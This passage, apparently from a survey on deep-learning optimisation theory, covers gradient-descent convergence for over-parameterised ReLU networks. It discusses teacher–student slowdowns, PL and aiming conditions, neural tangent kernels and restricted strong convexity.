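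Gradient descent may well converge even where one-point strong convexity fails. Unlike the quadratic counterexample, the ReLU loss pulls oppositely displaced neurons back together, though weakly. *A Local Convergence Theory for Mildly Over-Parameterized Two-Layer Neural Network* (2021) proves that plain gradient descent converges from any starting point with low enough loss. Its proof uses a lower bound on the gradient instead of one-point strong convexity.

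### Splitting a neuron at a bad minimum

Splitting can also help GD, because it can turn a bad local minimum into a saddle point. Safran and colleagues prove (Theorem 8) that any bad minimum with n ≤ k neurons whose lengths add up to at most k has a neuron that can be split in any proportion to give a saddle. As in Theorem 3, pulling the two parts apart raises the output near the boundary where they switch on, which lowers the loss if the student's output is too low there on a suitable average. In runs with 6 to 100 neurons, every bad minimum that GD found satisfied the length condition, and splitting any of its neurons gave a saddle. *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) works out more generally which splits produce saddles.

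Theorem 8 covers only points that arise by splitting, and a wider network may have other bad minima. Even when there is a way down, GD may not find it. *Benignity of loss landscape with weight decay requires both large overparametrization and initialization* (2025) cites Boursier and Flammarion's result that even infinitely wide ReLU networks can converge to bad local minima if their initial weights are small enough.

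## How fast gradient descent converges when there are extra neurons

Near a good minimum, gradient descent with extra neurons still converges, but no longer exponentially. Xu and Du (2023) proved this in *Over-Parameterization Exponentially Slows Down Gradient Descent for Learning a Single Neuron* for the simplest case in which the minima are connected, where the student has n ≥ 2 ReLU neurons and the teacher has a single neuron v. When the weights start small and random, the loss after T steps falls like 1/T³ and no faster, whereas a student with one neuron converges exponentially. This result is for the population loss. On a finite training set, very wide networks can converge exponentially, as the next section explains.

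### Where the exponent comes from

Take the two-neuron example from the last section, with v of length 1, w₁ = v/2 + εu and w₂ = v/2 − εu. The loss F is about 8ε³/(3π). Under gradient flow the two neurons stay mirror images of each other and their sum stays equal to v, so only ε changes. Since a change in ε moves both neurons, dF/dε is twice the gradient component on either one, and

dε/dt = −½ dF/dε ≈ −4ε²/π.

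The solution is 1/ε(t) = 1/ε(0) + 4t/π. For large t this makes ε about π/(4t) and the loss about π²/(24t³), or 0.41/t³. (Xu and Du put a factor of ½ in front of the loss, so in their setting ε shrinks at half this speed.)

If both neurons instead move in the same direction, to v/2 + εu, then dε/dt ≈ −2ε and the loss falls exponentially. The table compares the two cases for a step size of 0.1 and a starting loss of 8.4 × 10⁻⁴, which is the loss when the neurons are displaced by 0.1 in opposite directions.

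| Target loss | Steps, opposite displacements | Steps, shared displacement |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | about 670 | about 15 |
| 10⁻⁹ | about 7,400 | about 31 |
| 10⁻¹² | about 74,000 | about 46 |

This symmetric example shows only that convergence is slow from some starting points. Xu and Du point out that GD still converges exponentially if all student neurons start parallel to v, or if they all start with the same weights. To show that GD almost never converges this fast from a random start, they track the sum of the distances between the student neurons' components perpendicular to v. Under gradient flow this sum shrinks no faster than 1/t, provided that at the start none of these components is zero and they don't all point the same way. The loss is at least a constant times the cube of the sum, so it can't fall faster than 1/t³.

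The proof of the upper bound divides training into three phases. In the first, the neurons are short and turn towards v. In the second, they grow, and the gap between the length of v and the sum of their components along v shrinks exponentially. The third, slow phase begins when this gap is small. To connect the phases, Xu and Du assume starting weights with a standard deviation of at most about n^(−4226)‖v‖/√d. For two neurons, n^(−4226) is about 10⁻¹²⁷². Nobody would use such small starting weights in practice, but the convergence rate doesn't seem to depend on them. In their experiments, with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a step size of 0.05, the exponent also drifted towards −3.

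### A reference point that moves with the weights

For the slow phase, Xu and Du need a lower bound on the gradient. Let R(z) be the student's output minus the teacher's, so that their loss is L = ½E[R²]. The global minima have the form w* = (α₁v, …, α_n v), where the α_i are non-negative and add up to 1. For any of them, writing out the gradient gives

⟨∇L, w − w*⟩ = 2L + E[R·C].

Here C(z) is the sum of α_i|⟨v, z⟩| over the student neurons i that are active on z when v is not, or inactive when v is active. If the student's weight vectors add up to v, then R is never negative and the last term can only help. In the two-neuron example it contributes another L, which is why the inner product there is three times the loss. If the weight vectors add up to v + r instead, the last term can be negative, but Xu and Du bound the damage by a multiple of φ²‖r‖‖v‖, where φ is the largest angle between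 a student neuron and v. Once the loss is small and the neurons have comparable lengths, this is at most L, so

⟨∇L, w − w*⟩ ≥ L.

This is the quasar-convexity inequality with θ = 1, and in this region it holds for every global minimum w*. With a fixed w*, however, it yields only a loss of order 1/T. Xu and Du get the better rate by choosing w* afresh at every step. They set α_i = h_i/(h₁ + … + h_n), where h_i is the component of w_i along v, so each student neuron aims for a share of v in proportion to what it already covers. The distance to this w* is at most of order L^(1/3). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, ‖∇L‖ is at least L divided by the distance, and hence

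‖∇L‖ ≥ cL^(2/3)

for some c > 0 that depends on n and ‖v‖. Under gradient flow, L falls at the rate ‖∇L‖² ≥ c²L^(4/3). Then L^(−1/3) grows at a rate of at least c²/3, and L is at most of order 1/t³. The PL condition would require an exponent of ½ in place of ⅔. With ⅔, the PL ratio can go to zero, but no faster than L^(1/3).

The two bounds combine into

⟨∇L, w − w*⟩ ≥ L ≥ c′‖w − w*‖³.

A one-point condition therefore still holds with extra neurons, but the distance is cubed instead of squared and the reference point changes with the weights. Xu and Du's w* isn't always the nearest minimum, because they scale all the components by the same factor, whereas the nearest minimum divides the missing length equally among the neurons. The first inequality holds for every minimum, and the nearest one is no farther away than w*, so both inequalities also hold with the nearest minimum in place of w*.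 With that choice, the first inequality is the aiming condition.

The weights converge even though the reference point moves. When they travel a short distance ds under gradient flow, L falls by ‖∇L‖ds. Since ‖∇L‖ ≥ cL^(2/3), L^(1/3) falls by at least (c/3)ds, so the remaining path is at most 3L^(1/3)/c long. With the weaker bound ‖∇L‖ ≥ cL, the same calculation would give only a logarithmic bound that grows without limit as L approaches zero. Xu and Du use the corresponding path-length bound for GD to show that no student neuron comes close to zero, where the loss isn't smooth. Their proof also shows roughly which minimum GD reaches. Each neuron ends with a length between ‖v‖/(4n) and 4‖v‖/n, so from a small start no neuron ends up with nearly all of v.

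### Several teacher neurons

In *A Local Convergence Theory for Mildly Over-Parameterized Two-Layer Neural Network*, Zhou, Ge and Jin allow r teacher neurons and any number m ≥ r of student neurons. They assume that the angle between any two teacher vectors is at least Δ, that the vectors' lengths lie between two positive bounds, and that the initial loss is below a threshold polynomial in Δ, 1/r and those bounds. Gradient descent with a small enough step size η then brings the loss below ε within O(r w_max/(ηε)) steps, where w_max is the upper bound on the lengths, so the loss falls at least as fast as 1/T in the number of steps T. Neither the threshold nor the rate depends on m.

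The neurons output the absolute value |⟨w, z⟩| instead of max(0, ⟨w, z⟩), and the student weights each output by ‖w‖, which makes the loss smoother. The absolute value matters because a ReLU student can have zero loss without matching the teacher's neurons. For example, three teacher vectors of equal length in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another, sum to zero, so a student with the three opposite vectors computes the same function. With absolute values, w and −w are the same neuron, and at zero loss every student neuron has the direction of a teacher neuron.

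Zhou, Ge and Jin assign each student neuron to the teacher neuron closest to it in angle. They then construct a direction in which to move the weights:

- Student neurons within a small angle of their teacher neuron move towards a share of it. Any non-negative shares will do, as long as the targets together reproduce the teacher neuron.
- Student neurons that are not close to any teacher neuron move towards zero.

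When the loss L is small, the inner product of the gradient with the negative of this direction is at least L. The first step of the proof is to show that every teacher neuron has a student neuron within an angle of order L^(1/3). A neuron with weights w outputs |⟨w, z⟩| on input z, which has a kink where ⟨w, z⟩ = 0. If every student neuron is at a larger angle from some teacher neuron, then in a thin slab around that teacher neuron's kink, the student neurons are nearly linear on most inputs. They can't reproduce the kink, so the loss must be large.

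Zhou, Ge and Jin then replace each group of student neurons with the sum of its vectors, each weighted by its length. As in Theorem 6 of Safran and colleagues, this reduces the problem to the exactly parameterised case, up to an error. Without the error, the loss would be strongly convex in the sums, with a constant of order Δ³/r³. The error comes from inputs on which a student neuron and its teacher neuron have opposite signs. Zhou, Ge and Jin show that it is small enough for the sums to lie close to the teacher's vectors.

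In each proof in the table, the inner product is at least a constant times the loss L, so the gradient norm is at least of order L divided by the distance to the reference point. The convergence rates differ because the proofs bound that distance differently.

| Proof | Reference point for a student neuron | Distance | Gradient at least of order | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-point strong convexity, exactly parameterised | its own teacher vector | L^(1/2) | L^(1/2) | exponential |
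| Xu and Du | a share of v in proportion to its component along v | L^(1/3) | L^(2/3) | 1/T³ |
| Zhou, Ge and Jin | a share of the nearest teacher vector, or zero | bounded | L | 1/T |

Zhou, Ge and Jin treat the distance as a constant because they allow any shares. Xu and Du added a choice of shares that depends on the current weights, but they prove the 1/T³ rate only for a single teacher neuron.

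Requiring a small initial loss is a serious restriction. Zhou, Ge and Jin can guarantee it by drawing random directions and fitting the lengths, but this takes a number of student neurons exponential in the input dimension d. If they first estimate the subspace that the teacher's vectors span, the number is exponential in r instead. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons*, note that analyses with more than one teacher neuron have generally assumed either a good initialisation or exponentially many student neurons. They make neither assumption for a student and teacher with two ReLU neurons each. If the teacher's vectors have length 1 and are at most 90 degrees apart, gradient flow recovers the teacher's weights from almost every initialisation.

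That student has no extra neurons, and its training slows down partway through. Starting from small weights, both neurons first approach the saddle halfway between the teacher's vectors, which Tian found for perpendicular vectors. In simulations, the time to leave the saddle region grew like ½ log d, while the time from there to the minimum hardly depended on d.

### Linear targets and the PL condition

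The PL condition can fail not only near the global minima but also at points where the loss is large. Tinaz, Xie and Soltanolkotabi (2026), in *When Both Layers Learn*, study two ReLU neurons that have to learn a linear function ⟨a, z⟩. The network computes b₁ max(0, ⟨w₁, z⟩) − b₂ max(0, ⟨w₂, z⟩), and GD trains both the w's and the b's. With b₁ and b₂ positive, the solution is b₁w₁ = a and b₂w₂ = −a, so that one neuron covers each half of the inputs. The other stationary points are

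b₁w₁ = (c + 1)a, b₂w₂ = ca, with c > 0 or c < −1.

For c > 0, both neurons point along a. The difference between their outputs matches the target where ⟨a, z⟩ is positive, but where it is negative both neurons are inactive, so the errors there produce no gradient. The loss is ‖a‖²/4 for every such c. Since the gradient is zero, the PL condition fails for every constant on any region that contains one of these points. These points are saddles without a direction of negative curvature, so the usual arguments for escaping saddles don't apply.

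Tinaz and colleagues prove that GD avoids them if the starting weights are small and random and b₁ and b₂ are positive. After a short initial period, the products b₁w₁ and b₂w₂ converge exponentially to a and −a, and the number of training examples only has to be proportional to d. The reference point is fixed if we measure distance in these products. A linear function needs at least two neurons, so this student is exactly parameterised, and it converges exponentially like other exactly parameterised students.

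### Which solution SGD selects

With four or more neurons, a linear function ⟨a, z⟩ has many exact representations. For any vectors b and c that sum to a, two neurons with weights b and −b, one added and the other subtracted, compute ⟨b, z⟩. Two more compute ⟨c, z⟩ in the same way, so the four together compute ⟨a, z⟩, even if none of their weight vectors points along a. The error is zero on every input, so SGD that starts at such a solution stays there.

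Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues (2026), in *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks*, prove that SGD turns every neuron towards a or −a if the initial weights are small enough. While the weights are small, the network's output is negligible, so the target alone determines the gradient. For Gaussian inputs, the average of ⟨a, z⟩z over the half of the inputs on which a neuron is active is proportional to a, whichever way the neuron points. Each neuron's component along a or −a therefore grows, and its output weight grows with it, while the rest of its weight vector stays about as small as it was. Neurons that start slightly larger or better aligned become larger than the others early in training, and each neuron's share of the function then stays nearly fixed for the rest of training.

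The solutions that SGD selects also have the smallest total strength of any exact fit, where a neuron's strength is the length of its weight vector times the size of its output weight. Only aligned exact fits reach this minimum. In the example above, the total is 2‖b‖ + 2‖c‖, which is at least 2‖a‖ by the triangle inequality.

The theorem covers a run with one fixed data set, one example per step and no regularisation. But an error of order ε requires starting strengths of order ε⁴. Reducing the error further requires a new run with smaller starting weights and a smaller step size, so the theorem gives no long-run rate comparable to 1/T³. Small starting weights may also be essential. In a four-neuron run by Tinaz and colleagues, no single neuron lined up with a or −a, although the sum of the neurons with positive output weights and the sum of those with negative output weights did.

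### More successes, slower finish

Runs with extra neurons reach a global minimum more often, even though they converge more slowly at the end. Huang and colleagues closely reproduced Safran and Shamir's original counts using 10,000 random starts for each width. The table gives the percentage of runs that reached a global minimum and the percentage that had reached neither a global nor a local minimum when the simulation ended.

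| Teacher neurons | Success, equal width | Success, one extra neuron | Unfinished, equal width | Unfinished, one extra neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 86.1 | 99.7 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 11 | 55.9 | 94.3 | 0.34 | 1.92 |
| 14 | 28.1 | 81.2 | 0.23 | 5.34 |
| 17 | 13.2 | 57.5 | 0.03 | 5.62 |
| 19 | 7.4 | 44.2 | 0.08 | 4.30 |

Huang and colleagues report success rates of 99.6% in one set of runs and 77.5% in another, both with 17 teacher neurons and two extra student neurons. Slower convergence would produce the growing share of unfinished runs, but runs that linger near saddles would also add to it.

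Both effects come from how the loss changes when two neurons that share a direction move apart. It falls at a bad minimum but hardly changes near a good one, so GD takes a long time to bring the neurons back together there. Linear targets show the first effect in a simpler form. In the experiments of Tinaz and colleagues with two neurons and random output weights, GD got stuck only when both output weights started with the same sign, which has a probability of ½. With k neurons, the probability that all signs agree is 2^(1−k), or one in eight for k = 4.

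Gradient descent can still get stuck when there are extra neurons. With one extra neuron, none of Huang and colleagues' runs for 17 teacher neurons ended with exactly one misaligned neuron, but about 11% still ended with three and 9% with four. The neurons must also be free to change length. When Huang and colleagues fixed every student neuron's length, two surplus neurons could not shrink to reduce their effect on the output, and the loss never reached zero.

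For some teachers, no amount of width removes the bad minima. *Removing Spurious Minima for Planar Features by Skip Connections* (Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) constructs a teacher with three ReLU neurons and two inputs for which bad local minima exist at every student width of three or more. Adding a trainable linear term to the network's output removes them. With this term, a student at least as wide as its teacher has no bad minima with non-negative output weights, as long as the teacher's vectors lie in a plane and its output weights are positive. The linear term in effect turns ReLU neurons into the absolute-value neurons that Zhou, Ge and Jin use, so their choice of activation avoids this obstacle. Sandbrink and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which students twice as wide as their teacher rarely matched the hardest teachers.

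Adding one neuron is usually worth the slower convergence. At the success rates in the table, a student for 17 teacher neurons needs between seven and eight attempts on average if it also has 17 neurons, but fewer than two if it has 18. More steps don't help a run that is stuck in a bad minimum, but they keep improving a slow run near a good one. Slow convergence matters mainly when the target loss is very low, and by then the extra neurons have already helped the run avoid bad minima. Replacing w₁ and w₂ in the two-neuron example with the single neuron w₁ + w₂ gives v exactly. With perpendicular teacher vectors, merging each group of student neurons once GD is close enough to a good minimum would leave an exactly parameterised student near an isolated minimum, where one-point strong convexity holds and GD converges exponentially.

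## Very wide networks: the nearest minimum as reference point

If a network has more parameters than training examples, the weights with zero training loss usually form a high-dimensional surface, so no single minimum can serve as the reference point for one-point strong convexity. Near the initial weights of a sufficiently wide network, however, the inequality holds with the nearest minimum as the reference point, and both GD and SGD converge exponentially. The proofs require networks far wider than any in use, and researchers have since looked for weaker assumptions.

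"Over-parameterised" now has the wide sense, and the loss is the error on n training examples instead of a population average.

### A curved surface of solutions

Let w be the vector of all p parameters and R(w) the vector of the n errors (prediction minus label), so that the loss is L(w) = ½‖R(w)‖². Reaching zero loss means solving n equations in p unknowns. If p > n, the solutions generally form a smooth surface of dimension p − n, and *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) assumes this throughout. For a network with a million parameters and 60,000 training examples, the surface would have 940,000 dimensions.

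Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2021), in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, point out that such a loss is generally not convex in any neighbourhood of a minimum, however small. If a function is convex on a ball, its minimisers in that ball form a convex set, so every point on the segment between two of them is also a minimiser. Here the minimisers are the solutions of non-linear equations, and they generally form a surface that curves everywhere, so some of these segments leave the surface.

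The Hessian leads to the same conclusion. If J is the n × p matrix of first derivatives of R, then

∇²L = JᵀJ + Σ_i R_i ∇²R_i.

The first term vanishes in at least p − n directions, so the second term determines the sign of the curvature there. The error R_i takes both signs near a typical minimum, so any curvature of R_i in those directions makes the loss curve downwards on one side. Liu, Zhu and Belkin prove that the loss is not convex near a minimum where J is nonzero and some ∇²R_i has rank above 2n. A matrix of that rank has at least n + 1 eigenvalues of the same sign, and JᵀJ can offset at most n of them.

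The smallest example has two parameters and one training example:

L(x, y) = ½(y − ax²)², with a > 0.

The loss is zero on the parabola y = ax². At the point (0, s), the second derivative in the x direction is −2as, which is negative for every s > 0.

*Stochastic Optimization and Data Science* (2026) recommends working with the PL condition, a growth condition or the distance to the solution set even for linear regression with more parameters than examples, where the loss is convex and the minima form a flat surface. These are also the natural candidates for neural networks, because their loss is not convex.

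### The neural tangent kernel

PL can hold on a curved surface of minima because it involves neither convexity nor a reference point. The gradient of the loss is JᵀR, so

½‖∇L‖² = ½Rᵀ(JJᵀ)R ≥ λ_min(JJᵀ) · ½‖R‖² = λ_min(JJᵀ) · L.

The n × n matrix K = JJᵀ is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). Its entry in row i and column k is the inner product of the gradients of the network's predictions on examples i and k. The smallest eigenvalue of K is a PL constant at w. If it is zero, there is some combination of errors that no small change of the weights can reduce to first order. Some choice of labels produces exactly this combination, and PL then fails at w. For the parabola, K is the number 1 + 4a²x², so PL holds on the whole plane with constant 1.

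If p < n, the kernel is singular everywhere, because its rank is at most p. If p > n, we expect it to be singular only on a set whose dimension is p − n + 1 lower than that of the parameter space. Liu, Zhu and Belkin conclude that PL should hold on most, but not all, of the space.

A convergence proof needs a lower bound on the eigenvalue along the whole path of GD. Wide networks provide one because their kernel hardly changes during training. Consider a network with one hidden layer of m neurons,

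f(w; z) = (1/√m) Σ_j v_j φ(⟨w_j, z⟩),

where the activation φ is smooth and the output weights v_j are fixed at +1 or −1. Its kernel has the entries

K_ik = ⟨z_i, z_k⟩ · (1/m) Σ_j φ′(⟨w_j, z_i⟩) φ′(⟨w_j, z_k⟩).

With random initial weights, the kernel is an average over m independent neurons, so for large m it is close to its expected value. The expected kernel is positive definite for non-degenerate data. A common requirement is that no two inputs are parallel, which *Large-Time Analysis of the Langevin Dynamics for Energies Fulfilling Polyak-Łojasiewicz Conditions* (2025) also assumes.

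The Hessian of f with respect to the weights is block diagonal, with one block v_j φ″(⟨w_j, z⟩) zzᵀ/√m per neuron, so its norm is at most b‖z‖²/√m, where b is the largest value of |φ″|. The norm of the gradient stays of order 1 as m grows. Within any fixed distance of the initial weights, a wide enough network is therefore almost linear in its weights and has an almost constant kernel. Each neuron moves very little, but together these movements change the output enough to fit the training data.

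### PL on a ball

Liu, Zhu and Belkin turn this into a condition on the width. Suppose that on a ball of radius r around the initial weights, the second derivatives of each prediction have norm at most h and the norm of J is at most G. Moving a distance r changes J by at most √n·rh, and hence K by at most 2G√n·rh. If λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel at the initial weights, it stays above λ₀/2 on the whole ball as long as

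h ≤ λ₀/(4G√n·r).

For a network with l hidden layers, h is of order r^(3l)/√m up to logarithms, where m is the width of the narrowest hidden layer. Solving for m gives the width requirement

m of order n·r^(6l+2)/λ₀², up to logarithms.

The ball must also contain the whole path. Under gradient flow, PL with constant λ₀/2 limits the path length to 2√(L(w₀)/λ₀), where w₀ is the initial weight vector. If the initial loss is of order 1, a radius of order 1/√λ₀ is enough. Liu, Zhu and Belkin use a larger radius for GD, of order 1/λ₀. Without assuming that the network can fit the data, they prove that the ball contains a point with zero loss and that GD converges to such a point exponentially.

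They extend the result to convolutional and residual networks, and to networks that apply a non-linear function to the output. In that last case the kernel is no longer nearly constant, but PL still holds if the slope of the output function stays away from zero. *Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers* (2026) uses the tangent kernels of an idealised transformer's attention layers to derive PL around well-chosen initial parameters.

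### The aiming condition

To control the gradient's direction, which PL leaves free, Liu, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues (2023), in *Aiming towards the minimizers*, introduced the aiming condition,

⟨∇L(w), w − w̄⟩ ≥ θL(w) for some θ > 0,

where w̄ is the minimiser nearest to w and the minimum loss is zero. This is the quasar-convexity inequality with a reference point that changes with w.

The parabola shows what difference this makes. Let s = y − ax² be the height of (x, y) above the parabola, and take the minimiser (c, ac²) as reference point. The inner product of the gradient with (x − c, y − ac²) works out as

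s² − as(x − c)² = 2L − as(x − c)².

If c is fixed, this is negative whenever 0 < s < a(x − c)². Every neighbourhood of the origin contains such points for each minimiser in it, so the loss is not quasar-convex there relative to any of them. With a = 1 and the origin as reference point, the inner product at (0.1, 0.011) is −9 × 10⁻⁶. A small gradient step from there moves towards the parabola but away from the origin.

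Now let (c, ac²) be the minimiser nearest to (x, y) instead. The point of the parabola directly above or below (x, y) is at distance |s|, so the nearest minimiser is no farther away, and (x − c)² ≤ s². The inner product is then at least 2(1 − a|s|)L. Aiming holds with θ = 1 wherever |s| ≤ 1/(2a), and θ approaches 2 as (x, y) approaches the parabola.

Liu, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues prove that this is typical of smooth losses with quadratic growth, L(w) ≥ (α/2)‖w − w̄‖². Consider the loss along the segment from w̄ to w, where it starts at zero with zero slope. If it were exactly quadratic there, say ct² at distance t, then t times the slope would be 2ct², which is twice the loss, and θ would be 2. If the Hessian changes by at most H per unit of distance, the deviation from this is at most (5H/6)d³, where d = ‖w − w̄‖. Quadratic growth gives d² ≤ 2L/α, so the deviation is at most (5Hd/(3α))L,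 and

⟨∇L(w), w − w̄⟩ ≥ (2 − 5Hd/(3α)) L(w).

Within a distance r of the minima, aiming therefore holds with θ = 2 − 5Hr/(3α), provided that r < 6α/(5H).

Aiming and quadratic growth together give back the one-point inequality:

⟨∇L(w), w − w̄⟩ ≥ θL(w) ≥ (θα/2)‖w − w̄‖².

This is the restricted secant inequality with constant θα/2. Near a surface of minima where the loss is smooth and grows quadratically, one-point strong convexity therefore fails for every fixed reference point but holds when the reference point is the nearest minimum.

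Both assumptions matter. When two ReLU neurons share a teacher neuron and move in opposite directions, aiming holds but quadratic growth fails, and GD converges slowly. *Broximal Alignment for Global Non-Convex Optimization* (2026) notes that Liu, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues never use aiming by itself. One can still prove slower convergence without quadratic growth. *Why Do We Need Warm-up?* (2025) studies SGD with steps that shrink when the loss on the current batch is large. It uses aiming to show that the loss, capped at a constant and averaged over K steps, is of order 1/K.

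### What aiming adds for SGD

The basic theorem for SGD had an error floor because the gradient noise persisted at the minimum. If the network fits every example exactly, the noise vanishes there. To see how fast, suppose L is the average of non-negative losses ℓ_i, one per example, whose gradients are β-Lipschitz. A gradient step of size 1/β on ℓ_i lowers ℓ_i by at least ‖∇ℓ_i‖²/(2β). Since ℓ_i cannot fall below zero, ‖∇ℓ_i‖² ≤ 2βℓ_i. Averaging over the examples shows that the mean squared length of the stochastic gradient is at most 2βL(w).

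Let D be the distance from w to the nearest minimiser and D⁺ the same distance after one SGD step. Expanding the square as usual gives

E(D⁺)² ≤ D² − 2ηθL(w) + 2η²βL(w)

≤ (1 − αη(θ − βη)) D²,

where the second line uses quadratic growth and η < θ/β. The best step size is θ/(2β), for which the factor is 1 − αθ²/(4β).

Aiming helps because it gives a lower bound on the pull towards the minima in terms of the loss, and the loss also gives an upper bound on the noise. The restricted secant inequality with constant μ bounds the pull in terms of D² instead. Bounding the noise in terms of D² then requires L ≤ (β/2)D², which gives the same factor 1 − μ²/β² as the basic theorem.

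PL alone also gave a slow rate. Vaswani, Bach and Schmidt (2019), in *Fast and Faster Convergence of SGD for Over-Parameterized Models*, describe a theorem of Bassily, Belkin and Ma with the factor 1 − λ²/β² per step, where λ is the PL constant. They improve this to 1 − λ/(ρβ) if the mean squared stochastic gradient is at most ρ times the squared full gradient. But the general bound on ρ under PL is β/λ, which gives 1 − λ²/β² again. Liu, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues trained a network with four hidden layers on MNIST, and the ratio that ρ has to bound grew almost linearly over 1,000 passes through the data.

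For β/λ = β/α = 100, the guaranteed reduction per step is:

| Assumption, besides exact fit and smoothness | Quantity that shrinks | Reduction per step |
|---|---|---|
| PL | loss | 0.01% |
| Quadratic growth and aiming, θ = 1 | squared distance | 0.25% |
| Quadratic growth and aiming, θ = 2 | squared distance | 1% |

The faster rates fit practice better. In another MNIST run by Liu, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues, small-batch SGD and full GD, both with step size 0.1, reduced the loss almost equally fast per step. Close to the minima, PL implies quadratic growth, which together with a smooth Hessian implies aiming, so PL is not really at a disadvantage there. *Optimal Asymptotic Rates for (Stochastic) Gradient Descent under the Local PL-Condition* (2026) sharpens this by proving that, near suitable minima of a twice continuously differentiable loss with local PL, SGD eventually matches the best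 rate for strongly convex quadratics with the same curvature bounds.

### Aiming in wide networks

For a loss of the form ½‖R(w)‖² and any point u with zero loss,

⟨∇L(w), w − u⟩ = 2L(w) + ⟨R(w), J(w)(w − u) − R(w)⟩.

If the network were exactly linear in its weights, J(w)(w − u) would equal R(w) and the last term would vanish for every u. A linear model therefore satisfies the inequality with θ = 2 relative to any minimum, fixed or nearest. If J changes by at most H′ per unit of distance, the last term is at most ½H′‖R(w)‖‖w − u‖². When u is the nearest minimiser, quadratic growth bounds ‖w − u‖² by a multiple of the loss, so in a wide network the last term is a small fraction of the loss.

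Under the same width requirement as for PL, m of order n·r^(6l+2)/λ₀² up to logarithms, Liu, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues prove that two properties hold with high probability on a ball of radius r around the initial weights:

- The loss grows quadratically, with a constant α proportional to λ₀.
- Aiming holds with θ = 1.

The radius must be at least of order 1/√λ₀, the activations must be smooth, and the output layer must be linear. The restricted secant inequality then holds on the ball with a constant proportional to λ₀.

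For SGD one problem remains. The distance to the nearest minimiser shrinks on average, but that minimiser can itself move along the surface until the weights leave the ball. To rule this out, Liu, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues use a second inequality with a fixed minimiser v in the ball:

⟨∇L(w), w − v⟩ ≥ θL(w) − ρ′‖w − w̄‖,

where ρ′ is small for wide networks. The distance to v may then grow, but by an amount proportional to the distance from the surface. Since that distance shrinks geometrically on average, the total drift stays bounded. So the proof needs both kinds of reference point. The nearest minimiser shows that SGD makes progress, and the fixed one keeps it inside the ball.

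With a step size that depends on neither the width nor λ₀, SGD then takes on the order of (1/λ₀) log(1/ε) steps to reduce the squared distance to the surface by a factor ε. This guarantee can fail with probability δ, and the radius is now of order 1/(δ√λ₀). The required width is therefore proportional to δ^(−(6l+2)). With three hidden layers the exponent is −20, so halving δ multiplies the width by about a million. Liu, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues avoid this increase by running SGD several times from the same start and keeping a run whose loss on a small test batch is low.

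### The width objection

These widths are far larger than those used in practice. For example, if we ignore constants and logarithms and set λ₀ = 0.1 and r = 1/√λ₀ ≈ 3.2, the theorem requires a million neurons per training example with one hidden layer, and a trillion neurons in each layer per training example with three.

Earlier theorems had the same problem. *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) requires a width of order n⁴·2^(O(H)) for fully connected networks of depth H, and cites a requirement of order n³⁰H³⁰ from concurrent work by Allen-Zhu and colleagues. For ImageNet, a standard collection of about a million labelled images, the factors n⁴ and n³⁰ alone are about 10²⁴ and 10¹⁸⁰.

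A sufficient condition can be much stricter than necessary, and networks of ordinary width might satisfy the same inequalities for other reasons. The more serious objection is that the proofs cover training in which the weights stay so close to their initial values that the network behaves like a linear model with fixed features, whereas in practice networks change their features as they learn. Banerjee, Cisneros-Velarde and colleagues (2022), in *Restricted Strong Convexity of Deep Learning Models with Smooth Activations*, cite doubts raised in several studies about whether this regime explains the training of realistic networks. Measurements on trained networks have also found violations of aiming.

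The local theorem, with θ close to 2, does not depend on width, but it assumes quadratic growth and doesn't show that GD gets near the minima. The wide-network theorem establishes quadratic growth and shows that GD gets near a minimum. Its proof needs the extreme width to keep the kernel stable from the initial weights to the minimum.

A model may be unable to fit all its training examples if the data set is very large. For this case, Liu, Zhu and Belkin suggest requiring PL only where the loss exceeds some threshold ε. GD then converges exponentially until the loss falls below ε, regardless of the landscape below that level.

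### Strong convexity in restricted directions

Banerjee and colleagues replace the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel with a condition on a single vector. Let the loss be the average squared error, f_i the prediction on example i, and ḡ the average of the gradients ∇f_i at the current weights. In a direction u of length 1 the loss has curvature

(2/n) Σ_i ⟨∇f_i, u⟩² + (2/n) Σ_i (f_i − y_i) uᵀ∇²f_i u.

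The first term is at least 2⟨ḡ, u⟩², because an average of squares is at least the square of the average. If the cosine of the angle between u and ḡ is at least κ in absolute value, the first term is at least 2κ²‖ḡ‖². The second term is at most of order 1/√m. So if ‖ḡ‖² exceeds a multiple of 1/√m, the loss curves upwards in all directions that are not nearly perpendicular to ḡ.

This is restricted strong convexity. The inequality compares the loss at the current iterate, which is its reference point, with the loss at points in the permitted directions. The weights may move much farther than in the kernel proofs. Each hidden layer's weight matrix may change by up to order √m in spectral norm, which is comparable to its initial size. The bound on the second derivatives then depends polynomially on depth, whereas Liu, Zhu and Belkin's bound has the factor r^(3l).

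The condition can hold where the kernel is singular, for example when two training inputs are identical or the layers are narrower than the number of examples, but it guarantees less than a positive smallest eigenvalue would. A GD step closes a fixed share of the gap between the current loss and the lowest loss in the permitted directions nearby. The convergence theorem measures progress towards the lowest loss in the whole region, so it includes a factor 1 − γ_t, where γ_t is the share of the total gap that would remain even at the best permitted point. The condition does not keep γ_t away from 1. If the gradients of two predictions are parallel and the errors cancel, the loss can be stationary and positive although ḡ is large. This cannot happen when the kernel's smallest eigenvalue is positive.

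In experiments on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 512 training examples and three-layer networks, ‖ḡ‖ settled at a positive value, and its minimum during training increased with width. But Banerjee and colleagues chose the learning rate to keep training in the near-linear regime, so they did not test the condition outside that regime, where it would be most useful.

### A reference point that is not a minimum

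For classification with the logistic loss, no finite weights reach zero loss, so there is no minimiser to aim at. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification*, take as reference point any weights W̄ that have a low loss and lie near the initial weights W₀. For GD on a wide ReLU network they prove

‖W_{t+1} − W̄‖² ≤ ‖W_t − W̄‖² − ηL(W_t) + 3ηL(W̄).

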